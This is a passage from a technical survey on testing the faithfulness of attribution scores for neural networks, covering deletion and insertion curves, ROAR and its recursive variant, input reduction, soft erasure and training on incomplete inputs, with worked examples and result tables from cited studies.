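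In practice, the scores are also a poor guide to what would change the prediction. In the product 2 × 3 × 4, each number has a Shapley value of 8, yet raising the 2 by one adds 12 to the output, while raising the 4 by one adds only 6. In a single-feature example from Kumar and colleagues, the output is 2 − (x − 1)² and x is 0 on average. Someone with x = 1 gets a score of +2 for that feature and might conclude that a higher x would help, but the output is already at its maximum. A counterfactual explanation would avoid this problem because it gives a change to the input that would produce the desired output.

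Their most interesting example of redistribution concerns beetles that grow long wings if they live at a certain temperature and carry at least one of two mutations. People asked to explain the long wings prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. If long wings count as an output of 1, then in a beetle with both mutations the temperature has a Shapley value of 0.67 and each mutation has 0.17. If one mutation is removed, the wings stay long and the other mutation's value rises to 0.5, as it should, because that mutation is now necessary. But the temperature's value falls to 0.5, although the temperature is as necessary as before.

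The identity holds here, with a total gain of 0.17, and so do balanced contributions. The fall in the temperature's score makes sense as a change in its share of the credit, because the remaining mutation is now just as indispensable and the two split the total equally. But the fall is misleading to anyone who reads the score as a measure of necessity. For that purpose, the temperature's removal effect is the better number to report, since it is 1 both before and after.

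## Tests that delete or restore inputs in order of their scores

The results so far concern how scores ought to behave. To test them on real networks, researchers mostly delete parts of the input in order of their scores and watch the output:

1. Compute the attribution scores once, on the full input.
2. Remove the part with the highest score, run the network again and record the output.
3. Remove the part with the next-highest original score, and continue until a set share of the input is gone.
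4. Plot the outputs against the number of parts removed, and summarize the curve by an area.

The plot is a deletion curve, and it should drop early if the scores identify what the prediction depends on. An insertion curve starts from a blank input and restores the highest-scoring parts first, so it should rise early. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average drop in the output:

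$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\bigl[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\bigr]$$

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k removals. Many papers report the area under the deletion curve instead, for which lower is better.

Two related measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, test a chosen fraction of the words in a single step. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when one removes the highest-scoring words, and sufficiency is the drop when one keeps only those words. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Researchers usually average each measure over several fractions, such as 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words.

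An imaginary network returns 1 if a review contains "great" or "fun", and 0 otherwise. For the review "really great fun", the Shapley values are 0 for "really" and 0.5 for each of the other words.

| Order of removal | Outputs, from full review to empty | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| great, fun, really | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| great, really, fun | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 |
| really, great, fun | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 |

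The Shapley values rank "great" and "fun" above "really", which gives the best possible AOPC. Restoring the words in the same order gives outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the insertion curve has an average height of 0.75. The sufficiency of "great" is 0, a perfect result, because that word alone keeps the output at 1. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, a poor result, because "fun" keeps the output at 1 after "great" is removed.

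Removal effects do worse in this example. All three words have a removal effect of 0, so their order is random, which gives an AOPC of 0.33 on average. A score that exactly measures the effect of removing one word can therefore do worse than another score on a test that removes several.

The details of the test vary a lot between papers. Both curves depend on what replaces the removed parts, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the average color of the training images, because integrated gradients often uses a black image as its baseline and the test should use a different one. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the text at a time and records how often the predicted class flips, so a large area under the deletion curve becomes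 a good result. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces each point on the deletion curve with the lowest value so far. This keeps the curve from rising but hides any recovery of the output, which can be a sign that parts interact.

Samek and colleagues, in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), run the test from the highest score down and again from the lowest score up, then measure the gap between the two curves. They note that the gap depends on how regions are erased and which output is recorded, as well as on the attribution method.

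### Word deletion in 2016 and 2019

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, proposed word deletion as a test for text classifiers. Their network sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics with about 80% accuracy. They used 4,963 test posts of at least 100 words and deleted a word by setting its embedding to zero. In correctly classified posts, they first deleted the words with the highest scores for the true topic. Accuracy fell fastest when they ranked words by LRP, more slowly with squared gradients, and most slowly in random order.

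Deleting the lowest-scoring words first from misclassified posts was meant to remove the words that had misled the network. Accuracy rose most with LRP, whose negative scores had marked such words. Squared gradients did worse than random deletion. They are never negative, so the lowest ones only mark words that hardly matter.

In 2019, Arras and colleagues ran a similar test on 1,849 sentences from film reviews, using an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. They removed up to three words per sentence and measured the loss of accuracy on a scale where removing random words scores 0 and removing words chosen by their removal effects scores 100. The best version of LRP scored 97, gradient times input 66 and squared gradients 35. A version of LRP that splits relevance in half at each multiplication scored −3.

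Removal effects set the top of this scale because they are computed in nearly the same way as the test. But they failed on the subtraction task in the same paper, probably because the networks could not handle an input with one number missing. A deletion test is unlikely to reveal this kind of failure because it gives the network the same kind of incomplete input.

### LRP and removal effects in transformers

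The 2025 paper by You and colleagues tests whether LRP can replace removal effects, which take more compute, in a transformer. They masked words in BERT's attention and compared the scores on single sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset) and on full-length reviews (IMDB). The gap in the table is the average output when the lowest-scoring words are masked first, minus the average when the highest-scoring words are masked first.

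| Method | Correlation with removal effects, sentences | Gap, sentences | Correlation with removal effects, full reviews | Gap, full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effects | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP's scores are much closer to the removal effects than AttnLRP's on single sentences, but the advantage almost disappears on full reviews. You et al. suggest that words in longer texts are more correlated.

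Removal effects have a smaller gap than both versions of LRP, only about half as large on full reviews. Redundancy could explain this too, since a long review repeats its opinion and deleting any one word does little, as in "really great fun". If so, a low correlation between LRP and removal effects on long texts is weak evidence against LRP, because removal effects rank the words in those texts poorly.

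According to You and colleagues, much of AttnLRP's disagreement comes from softmax, the step that turns raw attention values into weights that add up to 1. When the raw values are all the same, softmax gives every word the same weight, and AttnLRP spreads relevance equally across the words, including those whose removal would change almost nothing. When the values are large but similar, the weights are also nearly equal, and a local approximation misses how much the output would change if a word were removed. CP-LRP avoids both problems by treating the weights as constants. Replacing AttnLRP's rule with CP-LRP's in one layer at a time helped most in the middle and later layers.

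They also found the bracketing problem from the product 2 × 3 × 4 in trained networks. Two small attention networks without softmax classified handwritten digits. They multiplied the same matrices but bracketed them differently, so they computed the same function. AttnLRP's scores for one network had a correlation of only 0.79 with its scores for the other, and the scores had almost no correlation with the effects of removing inputs. Integrated gradients gave both networks identical scores, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with the removal effects.

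Integrated gradients does much better in a weather model. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) deleted inputs from a forecasting network with about 4.8 million input values by replacing each with its average in the training data. They compared the order given by integrated gradients with a random order and an order based on the size of the inputs. Integrated gradients found the inputs that moved the forecast most, both for 50 random forecasts and for 50 with very large errors.

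The test never removed one input, the latest value of the target variable at the target location. The network copies this value straight to the output, so removing it would make any method that ranked it first look faithful.

### Damage or lost evidence

A review with half its words missing is unlike the reviews the classifier saw in training. Hooker and colleagues object to ordinary deletion tests for this reason in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). If the output drops, the network may have lost evidence, or it may just be handling an unfamiliar input badly.

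Hase, Xie and Bansal, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept the concern but think it needs a better argument. They reply that for a single trained network, the cause of the drop is not in doubt, because replacing the words changed the output, and that a network that had learned to handle such inputs would be a different network.

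Their own objection is that people expect a score to reflect what the network learned from its training data, but on out-of-distribution inputs the output also depends on the network's random initial weights and on settings the developer chose. Their hypothetical example is a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary and explained by replacing the word with a mask symbol. The mask symbol never appeared in training, so the classifier's output on it is largely an accident, and every removal effect includes that output. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the deletion curve are affected in the same way.

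Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from a model's input. They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, ten times each on two tasks, then removed 20, 50 or 80% of the words at random. Each method removed the same words, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the method. Replacing words with mask symbols or blocking attention to them reduced accuracy the least. With BERT on film reviews, zero embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than mask symbols did.

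Averaging over likely replacement words produces the most natural text, but it was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option. Plausible new words may add evidence of their own, which is a different problem from damage to the text.

The objection matters most when many words are missing. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that deleting one word lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 3.5 points on film reviews, 4.9 on sentence pairs and 1.1 on long reading-comprehension texts. Deleting about half the words, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. These losses come from removing real evidence as well as from damage caused by the deletion itself, so the damage from deleting one word must usually be small. The later part of a deletion curve, where many words are missing, is much less trustworthy.

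### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues propose retraining the network after removing pixels, a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They score every image in the training and test sets, blank out the highest-scoring pixels, train a new network from scratch on the edited images and measure its accuracy. To reduce the effect of chance, they train five networks for each attribution method and each share of pixels removed. The edited images are no longer out-of-distribution for the new network, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information. In a test on artificial data, accuracy after retraining held steady until 75% of the inputs had been removed, the point at which informative inputs began to be removed.

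On real images, Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that when ROAR was run on small photographs, accuracy didn't fall for integrated gradients and two other methods until 70% of the pixels were removed.

Redundancy is one explanation. Hooker and colleagues themselves warn that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant inputs are removed, because the new network can learn from evidence the original network ignored. ROAR therefore measures how much information is left in the images, which may differ from the information the original network used.

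In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) found another cause in the order in which pixels are removed. They tested plain gradients, smoothed gradients and integrated gradients on three image datasets. With 90% of the pixels removed, all three methods did worse than random under ROAR. Removing the pixels with the highest scores first leaves those with the most negative scores, which often belong to the object itself. A pixel can raise the raw score of the correct class and still lower that class's probability if it raises the scores of other classes more. Such a pixel gets a negative attribution score, so it stays in the image and helps the retrained network recognize the object.

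To address this, they keep the highest-scoring pixels instead of removing them, and measure how much accuracy survives. They also update only the network's last layer, on a tenth of the training images, instead of retraining the whole network. This is about 100 times faster and leaves most of the explained network unchanged. A companion test removes the pixels with the largest scores of either sign. A good method should produce a large area between the two accuracy curves.

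| Network (images) | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (handwritten digits) | 26.0 | 72.5 | |
| WideResNet (small photographs) | −1.4 | 20.0 | |
| EfficientNet (larger photographs) | −0.4 | 21.7 | |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 2.8 | 21.5 | 30.1 |
| Swin transformer (ImageNet) | −5.0 | 3.3 | 30.1 |

Integrated gradients comes first on the smaller image sets, as Cai and colleagues expected from theory, and they count this in favor of their tests. That reasoning is circular if the tests are meant to show whether integrated gradients works. The result on the Swin transformer is more convincing because, contrary to what they expected, integrated gradients did little better than a random ranking.

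They suggest the failure may occur because the output hardly changes along most of the line from baseline to input, or because the effects of interacting pixels cancel out. They illustrate cancellation with the function (x₁ − x₂)². At the point (1, 1), integrated gradients gives both inputs a score of 0, although changing either one alone would change the output. Cai and colleagues think added noise helps because it averages over different paths. Noise would not help in their example, where the total change in output is 0 and the two inputs are interchangeable. Any method that treats the inputs alike and whose scores add up to the total change must give both a score of 0.

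Tests that use retraining also favor blurry heatmaps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, two methods with smooth maps did slightly better than the proposed method, but smoothing the proposed method's maps removed the difference. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) confirms a persistent bias toward blurriness in ROAR and a related test, ROAD. Blurring a method's scores can therefore improve its result without revealing anything more about the network.

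### Replacing words by likely alternatives

Kim and colleagues reported that input marginalization, which averages the output over likely replacement words, beat the usual ways of removing words on 700 sentences from film reviews. Its area under the deletion curve was lower, at 0.497, compared with 0.528 for zero embeddings and 0.517 for the unknown-word placeholder. But their test also replaced words using BERT, the same model used to choose replacements when computing the scores.

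Pham and colleagues reproduced this result and added removal effects computed by plain deletion. They then ran the test both ways, where a lower area is better.

| Task | How the test removes words | Input marginalization | Plain deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews | Replaces them using BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs | Deletes them | 0.391 | 0.251 |
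| Sentence pairs | Replaces them using BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

In every row, the method that removes words in the same way as the test does better. Pham and colleagues expect the same bias in insertion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Because of this bias, the original comparison by Kim and colleagues provides almost no evidence for input marginalization, and a win for plain deletion under the deletion test would be equally weak evidence for deletion.

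They therefore used tests without this bias. Under ROAR on film reviews, removing the top 10% of words lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 74.6% with plain deletion scores and to 76.2% with input marginalization. The difference between the two methods was small but statistically significant. Random removal lowered accuracy only to 89.2%. The two methods did not differ significantly when 20% or 30% of the words were removed, or when BERT filled the gaps.

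Scores from plain deletion also agreed better overall with the words that people had highlighted, though that doesn't make them more faithful. When Pham and colleagues randomized the weights in the classifier's last layer, these scores changed sign more often than those from input marginalization (on film reviews, 71% of the time against 62%), as they should if they depend on the classifier. They found no evidence in any of these tests that input marginalization was better.

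One reason is that it assigns scores near zero to predictable words. In the phrase "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the weighted average over replacements comes almost entirely from the original sentence. Removing "hot" can therefore lower the output by at most 0.0003, however the classifier uses the word. A score near zero is reasonable as a measure of what "hot" adds to the rest of the sentence, but misleading as a measure of whether the classifier uses the word.

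Realistic replacements helped more when many words were missing. Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps in LIME's masked sentences, and the resulting scores did slightly but consistently better under three versions of ROAR. The scores did not match the words people highlighted any more closely. Some researchers use fluent counterfactual edits instead of deletion.

### Soft erasure

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, partly erase each word by an amount that depends on its score, instead of removing the whole word. Their tests randomly keep each number in a word's embedding or set it to zero. For a word with a score a between 0 and 1, the probability of keeping each number is a in the sufficiency test and 1 − a in the comprehensiveness test. In the comprehensiveness test, a word with a score of 0.75 and an embedding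 of 100 numbers would keep about 25 of them. Unlike the ordinary tests, these depend on the size of the scores as well as their order.

Zhao and Aletras compared the tests by checking how often each one rated a real explanation above a random one for the same input, across four text tasks and five attribution methods. That share rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency.

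Random guessing would score 0.5 without ties, so these results are poor even after the improvement. Ties may explain part of them, because both tests count any rise in the output as no change, and a tie counts as a failure to prefer the real explanation. The comparison also assumes that real scores are more faithful than random ones, which is what a faithfulness test is supposed to find out.

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) used soft erasure to rank ten attribution methods on six language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Its measure is the logarithm of the ratio of a method's result to that of random scores, so a negative value means the method did worse than random. On short factual prompts, two methods based on attention weights averaged −0.04 and −0.03, and gradient times input averaged 0.59. The paper's own method, which adds a limited amount of noise to one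 word's embedding at a time, averaged 1.81.

It also came first on average in the other two tasks, followed by removal effects. Soft erasure also corrupts embeddings, so the bias that Pham and colleagues found could affect these results. The lead over the other methods is large, but a test that doesn't alter embeddings would be better evidence for it.

### Training on incomplete inputs

Hase and colleagues change how the network is trained instead of changing the test. During training, they add a second copy of each text with the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its words, chosen at random. The network learns to handle missing words, so such inputs are no longer out-of-distribution. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. The method used to remove words also no longer mattered much.

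The special training changed the deletion metrics a great deal. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, a random search for the words whose removal hurt most lowered an ordinary BERT's confidence by 55.8 points on average, but lowered the specially trained BERT's by only 31.6. Some of the ordinary BERT's drop was therefore probably damage from strange inputs, although the two networks may also rely on different evidence. The comprehensiveness of integrated gradients on sentence pairs instead rose with the special training, from 34.0 to 43.2. LIME stayed ahead of integrated gradients on both metrics in all five datasets that Hase and colleagues report in detail, so that ranking at least doesn't seem to be a product of strange inputs.

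This is the most convincing of the replies because it lets researchers test the network that people will use, whereas ROAR trains a new one for each test. But it only helps developers who can train the network this way before they release it.

In the same experiments, a random search for the best set of words, limited to about 1,000 runs per explanation, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A more efficient search did better still. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a model to produce heatmaps that score well on the deletion and insertion curves. If a method optimizes the curve directly, a good curve shows that the optimization worked, but it is no longer independent evidence that the explanation is faithful, especially when the edited inputs are out-of-distribution and there are many odd ways to change the output.

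### Scores that stay fixed

Even a perfect version of the test would not show whether scores change consistently after a deletion, because it computes them only once. After deleting "great" from "really great fun", the standard test uses the old score of "fun" and does not recompute it. The replies above have the same limitation, since ROAR trains a new network but keeps the old ranking, and soft erasure uses the size of the original scores.

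The curve does contain some information about redistribution. For a method with conservation, the identity from the previous section also holds when one removes a whole set of parts S:

$$\sum_{j \notin S} \bigl(R'_j - R_j\bigr) = \sum_{i \in S} R_i - \bigl[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\bigr]$$

Every term on the right-hand side comes from the original scores and the deletion curve. We can therefore calculate the total change in the remaining scores at each point on the curve without recomputing them. In the example, "great" had a score of 0.5 and removing it left the output at 1, so the scores of the other two words must rise by a total of 0.5.

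But the deletion curve can't show which word gains the score that "great" had. Suppose two methods both start by giving "really" a score of 0 and "fun" and "great" 0.5 each. After "great" is deleted, the first method gives "fun" a score of 1 and "really" a score of 0, which is correct. The second gives each word 0.5, although the network ignores "really". Both methods conserve the total and have the same deletion curve, insertion curve and AOPC. Telling them apart requires recomputing the scores on the shortened review, as some recursive versions of the test do after each step.

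## Recomputing the scores after each deletion

Standard deletion tests remove the highest-scoring words first and keep the original scores throughout. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) instead removed the lowest-scoring word, rescored the remaining words, and repeated this for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. This procedure, which they call input reduction, should leave the words the prediction depends on most.

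Each word's score was how much removing it changed the model's confidence, which is the probability the model gives to its original prediction. For the reduction, Feng and colleagues approximated this score with gradient times input, which picked the same words for removal as the exact calculation.

They tried it on three tasks. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by picking out a few words from a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the hypothesis in SNLI. At each step they followed up to five of the lowest-scoring deletions, instead of only the lowest, to find the shortest inputs that left the prediction unchanged.

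The reduced inputs averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. In one SQuAD example, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

People could not do the same. Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly, and gave the full inputs to one group of crowd workers and the reduced inputs to another. On SQuAD, the workers' F1 score, which measures how much their answers overlap with the correct ones, was 80.58 with full questions and 31.72 with reduced ones. On VQA, accuracy fell from 76% to 41%. For SNLI pairs whose correct label was "neutral", accuracy fell only from 55% to 53%, probably because "neutral" is a natural guess when the hypothesis no longer makes sense.

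In another SQuAD example, the paragraph says where two football teams practiced, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word deleted is "Broncos". Without it, nobody could tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence stays around 0.9 until only "did practice Super?" is left. The low score for "Broncos" is faithful because the model does not need the word, so Feng and colleagues blame the model here rather than the explanation.

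### Shifting heatmaps

Their best-known example is the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" The first word deleted is "contest". In the second step, "advertisement" has the highest removal effect and "QuickBooks" has the lowest. After "QuickBooks" is deleted, "advertisement" has the lowest removal effect and is deleted next.

Feng and colleagues say a model has high first-order sensitivity to a word if removing it changes the output a lot, and high second-order sensitivity if removing it changes the explanation a lot. The heatmap shifts when the model has low first-order but high second-order sensitivity to the removed word. They argue that attribution scores represent the prediction as a weighted sum of words, which can mislead when the model combines words in a more complicated way.

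Removal effects have balanced contributions, which means that removing "QuickBooks" changes the score of "advertisement" by the same amount as removing "advertisement" changes the score of "QuickBooks". So if "QuickBooks" starts with a score of about zero, removing it can eliminate the score of "advertisement" only if removing "advertisement" makes the score of "QuickBooks" negative. The model must then be more confident with both words missing than with only "advertisement" missing.

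An imaginary model with this behavior could have the following outputs, with the rest of the question always present.

| Question | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Both words present | 0.9 |
| Without "QuickBooks" | 0.9 |
| Without "advertisement" | 0.4 |
| Without either word | 0.9 |

Here "QuickBooks" misleads the model unless "advertisement" is there to correct it. The removal effect of "advertisement" is 0.5, and it drops to 0 when "QuickBooks" is removed, because nothing is left to correct. This change describes the model accurately, even though it looks absurd on a heatmap.

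The Shapley values are 0.25 for "advertisement" and −0.25 for "QuickBooks". Deleting "QuickBooks" removes a score of −0.25 but leaves the output unchanged, so by the redistribution identity the score for "advertisement" falls by 0.25, to 0. A reader can partly anticipate this shift from the Shapley values, because the −0.25 shows that "QuickBooks" matters, whereas its removal effect of 0 suggests that one can ignore it.

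### Which shifts are legitimate

As the "great fun" example showed, a remaining word's score can legitimately rise because the two words were redundant, or fall because the remaining word depended on the deleted one. In the imaginary model, a score falls because the remaining word only corrected for the deleted one.

For a conserving method, the identity gives a first check. If the deleted word had a score of zero and deleting it doesn't change the output, a drop of 0.3 in the score for "advertisement" must be offset by a total rise of 0.3 in the other words' scores. The scores can pass this check even if the credit has moved to a word that the model ignores.

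Removal effects can't fail this way, because each score is the measured drop in the output. Even when a heatmap of exact removal effects shifts, it correctly shows how the model behaves on these particular shortened questions. We don't yet know whether we can learn anything from that behavior about how the model handles the full question.

The size of the scores also matters. If a model's output stays around 0.9 whichever word one removes, all the removal effects are close to zero, and tiny differences decide which word ranks first. A jump from first to last place may then mean little. Feng and colleagues show with an example that such shifts occur, but they do not measure how often they happen or how large they are.

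### Overconfidence

Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence. Training had rewarded the models for confident answers and never taught them to be unsure about a meaningless question. To test this, they trained the models further, on ordinary examples and reduced inputs together, to maximize

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\bigl(f(y \mid \tilde{x})\bigr)$$

The first sum rewards correct answers on ordinary examples. In the second, H is the entropy of the model's answers on a reduced input, which is highest when every answer is equally likely. The coefficient λ sets the weight of this entropy term.

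Accuracy on ordinary examples rose from 77.4 to 78.0 on SQuAD, stayed at 85.7 on SNLI and fell from 61.6 to 61.5 on VQA. When Feng and colleagues repeated input reduction on the new models, the reduced inputs were longer, and most were easier for people to answer.

| Task | Length before | Length after | Human accuracy before | Human accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
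| SNLI, premise implies hypothesis | 1.50 (all SNLI) | 2.20 (all SNLI) | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neutral | | | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | | | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

After this training, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "spend Astor money on?", a reasonable summary. Training on randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths did not help, so the improvement depended on using the inputs that had fooled the model. Overfitting late in training doesn't seem to be the cause, because models saved earlier gave similar results.

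Overconfidence is thus part of the explanation, at least on SQuAD, though on SNLI the inputs still shrank to about two words. The experiment is also weak evidence about redistribution, because Feng and colleagues measured the length and readability of the reduced inputs, not whether the heatmaps had become steadier. Overconfidence explains why a prediction stays the same through so many deletions, but not why one word's score drops sharply when another word is deleted.

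Feng and colleagues' remedy teaches a model to be unsure when only a few words are left. This also conflicts with the training on incomplete inputs that Hase and colleagues proposed, which teaches a model to answer from a few words. The same deletion would affect the two models differently, even though both could be accurate on full inputs. How confident a model should be in a fragment is partly the developer's decision, and the scores depend on that decision.

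### Strange inputs or real patterns

A second explanation is that reduced inputs are out-of-distribution, and input reduction selects those on which the model happens to keep its answer. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) makes this objection for images and reports a gradient-guided search for small sets of pixels that are enough for a confident prediction. For four random photographs and five random labels, the search always found pixels that gave the random label a confidence above 90%. If such a search can support any label, the pixels it finds for the correct label need not be those the model originally used.

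The fragments may also contain real evidence that people don't notice. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs to a model with a different design, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. An accident of one model's training would be unlikely to carry over so often. The wording of SNLI's hypotheses is also known to hint at the label, so a single word may be real evidence for the dataset's label.

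Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on images in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss reduced the model's confidence least, until only 5% of a small photograph was left. Four people classified such images correctly 19% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. A ResNet18 network classified 94.8% correctly, almost the same as on full images. New networks trained only on these remnants reached 95.0% on the remnants of test images. When the 5% was chosen at random instead, new networks reached only 51%.

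Carter and colleagues conclude that the remaining pixels contain real statistical patterns, and that overconfidence alone can't explain the result. But the choice of pixels may reveal the label, because it depended on which class the first network had predicted. Another ResNet18, trained separately on full images, classified only 25.8% of the same reduced images correctly. That is surprisingly low if the pixels carry a pattern that any good network would learn from ordinary photographs, although they take it to mean that networks can rely on many different patterns.

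Input reduction can also leave meaningful text. In *Adapt or Get Left Behind*, Rietzler, Stabinger and colleagues (2019) used it to explain how BERT judges the sentiment toward one item in a review, such as the dumplings at a restaurant. They never removed the words that name the item. Most of the reduced reviews they discuss still made sense. They attribute this to BERT's probabilities being good enough on shortened texts for this task.

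All three explanations could apply to the "advertisement" example at once. Only real interactions between words would make the shift informative about the full question. Separating the explanations would require recomputing the scores in a model that has learned to handle missing words.

### Recursive ROAR

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, recompute scores for a different purpose, to repair the retraining test ROAR. That test goes wrong when words are redundant, as in their example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a network uses only "great", a faithful method gives "liked" a low score, but a network retrained without "great" can use "liked" instead.

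Recursive ROAR scores the words again with the new network before masking any more:

1. Train a network and score the words in every text.
2. Mask the highest-scoring 10% and train a new network on the masked texts.
3. Score the remaining words with the new network, mask another 10%, and repeat until every word is masked.

In the example, "liked" should get a high score in the second round and be deleted next. Madsen and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried the same information about the label, using the weights of a linear model as scores. Recursive ROAR gave exactly the same curve as removing the four informative features first, while ordinary ROAR did worse.

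On real data, recomputing the scores changed some of the conclusions. The clearest case was a task in which a network had to tell from hospital records whether a patient had diabetes. The records were highly repetitive and averaged about 2,200 words. Plain gradients and gradient times input did not reliably beat random masking when the scores were computed only once, but they did when the scores were recomputed, in both an LSTM and RoBERTa. Integrated gradients also beat random masking in RoBERTa with recomputed scores. The earlier failures therefore came from the test rather than the scores.

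The size of each step also matters. When Madsen and colleagues deleted one word at a time and recomputed the gradient-based scores after each deletion, ten deletions lowered RoBERTa's performance on a question-answering task to 30%. Deleting about 30 words in one step had lowered it only to 65%. This difference is hard to explain unless the ranking changes considerably as words are deleted.

No single method was best across the recomputed tests. The table shows the area between each method's curve and the curve for random masking, as a percentage of the area for a method that brings performance to its minimum immediately. A value of zero or less means the method did no better than random masking.

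| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, LSTM | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 57.4 | 57.9 | 11.4 | 26.1 |
| Long film reviews | 3.1 | 25.4 | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| Film-review sentences | 7.6 | 26.1 | 37.8 | 32.9 |
| SNLI | 18.7 | 50.7 | −13.9 | 56.7 |
| Questions needing three facts | 73.0 | 34.0 | 25.9 | −27.9 |

On SNLI, integrated gradients is the best of the methods tested for RoBERTa but worse than random for the LSTM. Some of these numbers are very uncertain, especially the −27.9, but the differences between tasks are too large to be due to chance. Madsen and colleagues conclude that one has to test each method on the task and network in question.

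The test has its own flaw, which Madsen and colleagues call class leakage. Suppose "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews, and a method gives it a high score only in those reviews. Masking then removes "and" from the positive reviews but leaves it in the negative ones, so any review that still contains "and" must be negative. The new network can use this pattern to perform better, even with fewer words. The researchers say leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

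For redistribution, retraining is the bigger problem. The identity compares two explanations of the same network, but Recursive ROAR retrains the network in each round. If the score of "liked" rises after "great" is masked, the cause may be the masking or the retraining. Recursive ROAR shows that scores computed only once miss redundant words, but it can't show whether a single network's scores change consistently.

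### Recomputing without retraining

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, recompute the scores after each deletion but don't retrain the network. They train RoBERTa once, leaving half of the texts in each batch intact and masking the rest at a random rate between 0 and 100%. This didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary texts across 16 datasets. Using a statistical test that compares the network's internal activations with those on known inputs, they found almost no sign that the masked texts were out-of-distribution. To evaluate the attribution scores, they mask 10% of the words, recompute the scores with the same network, and repeat.

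Removal effects did very well on film-review sentences, scoring 171 on the scale above, compared with 106 for integrated gradients. Scores can exceed 100 because methods that distinguish evidence for and against a label can push the network into predicting the opposite label. A direct search for the most damaging order of masking scored 187, only slightly more than removal effects.

We would expect this when inputs are redundant. For the review "really great fun", removal effects computed once gave an average AOPC of 0.33. Recomputing them after each deletion increases the average to 0.42, because the removal effect of "fun" rises to 1 once "great" is gone, and the test then removes "fun" next.

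This setup comes closest to a proper test of redistribution, because the network stays the same and has learned to handle missing words. But the published results only show how fast performance falls. Since the scores are already recomputed at every step, one could test redistribution by comparing changes in the scores with changes in the output.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers have repeated these experiments on current language models. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) come closest in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, where they shorten the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. At each step, they try deleting each remaining token (a word or part of a word) in turn, remove the one whose deletion best preserves the likelihood of the text, and repeat the process with the tokens that are left.

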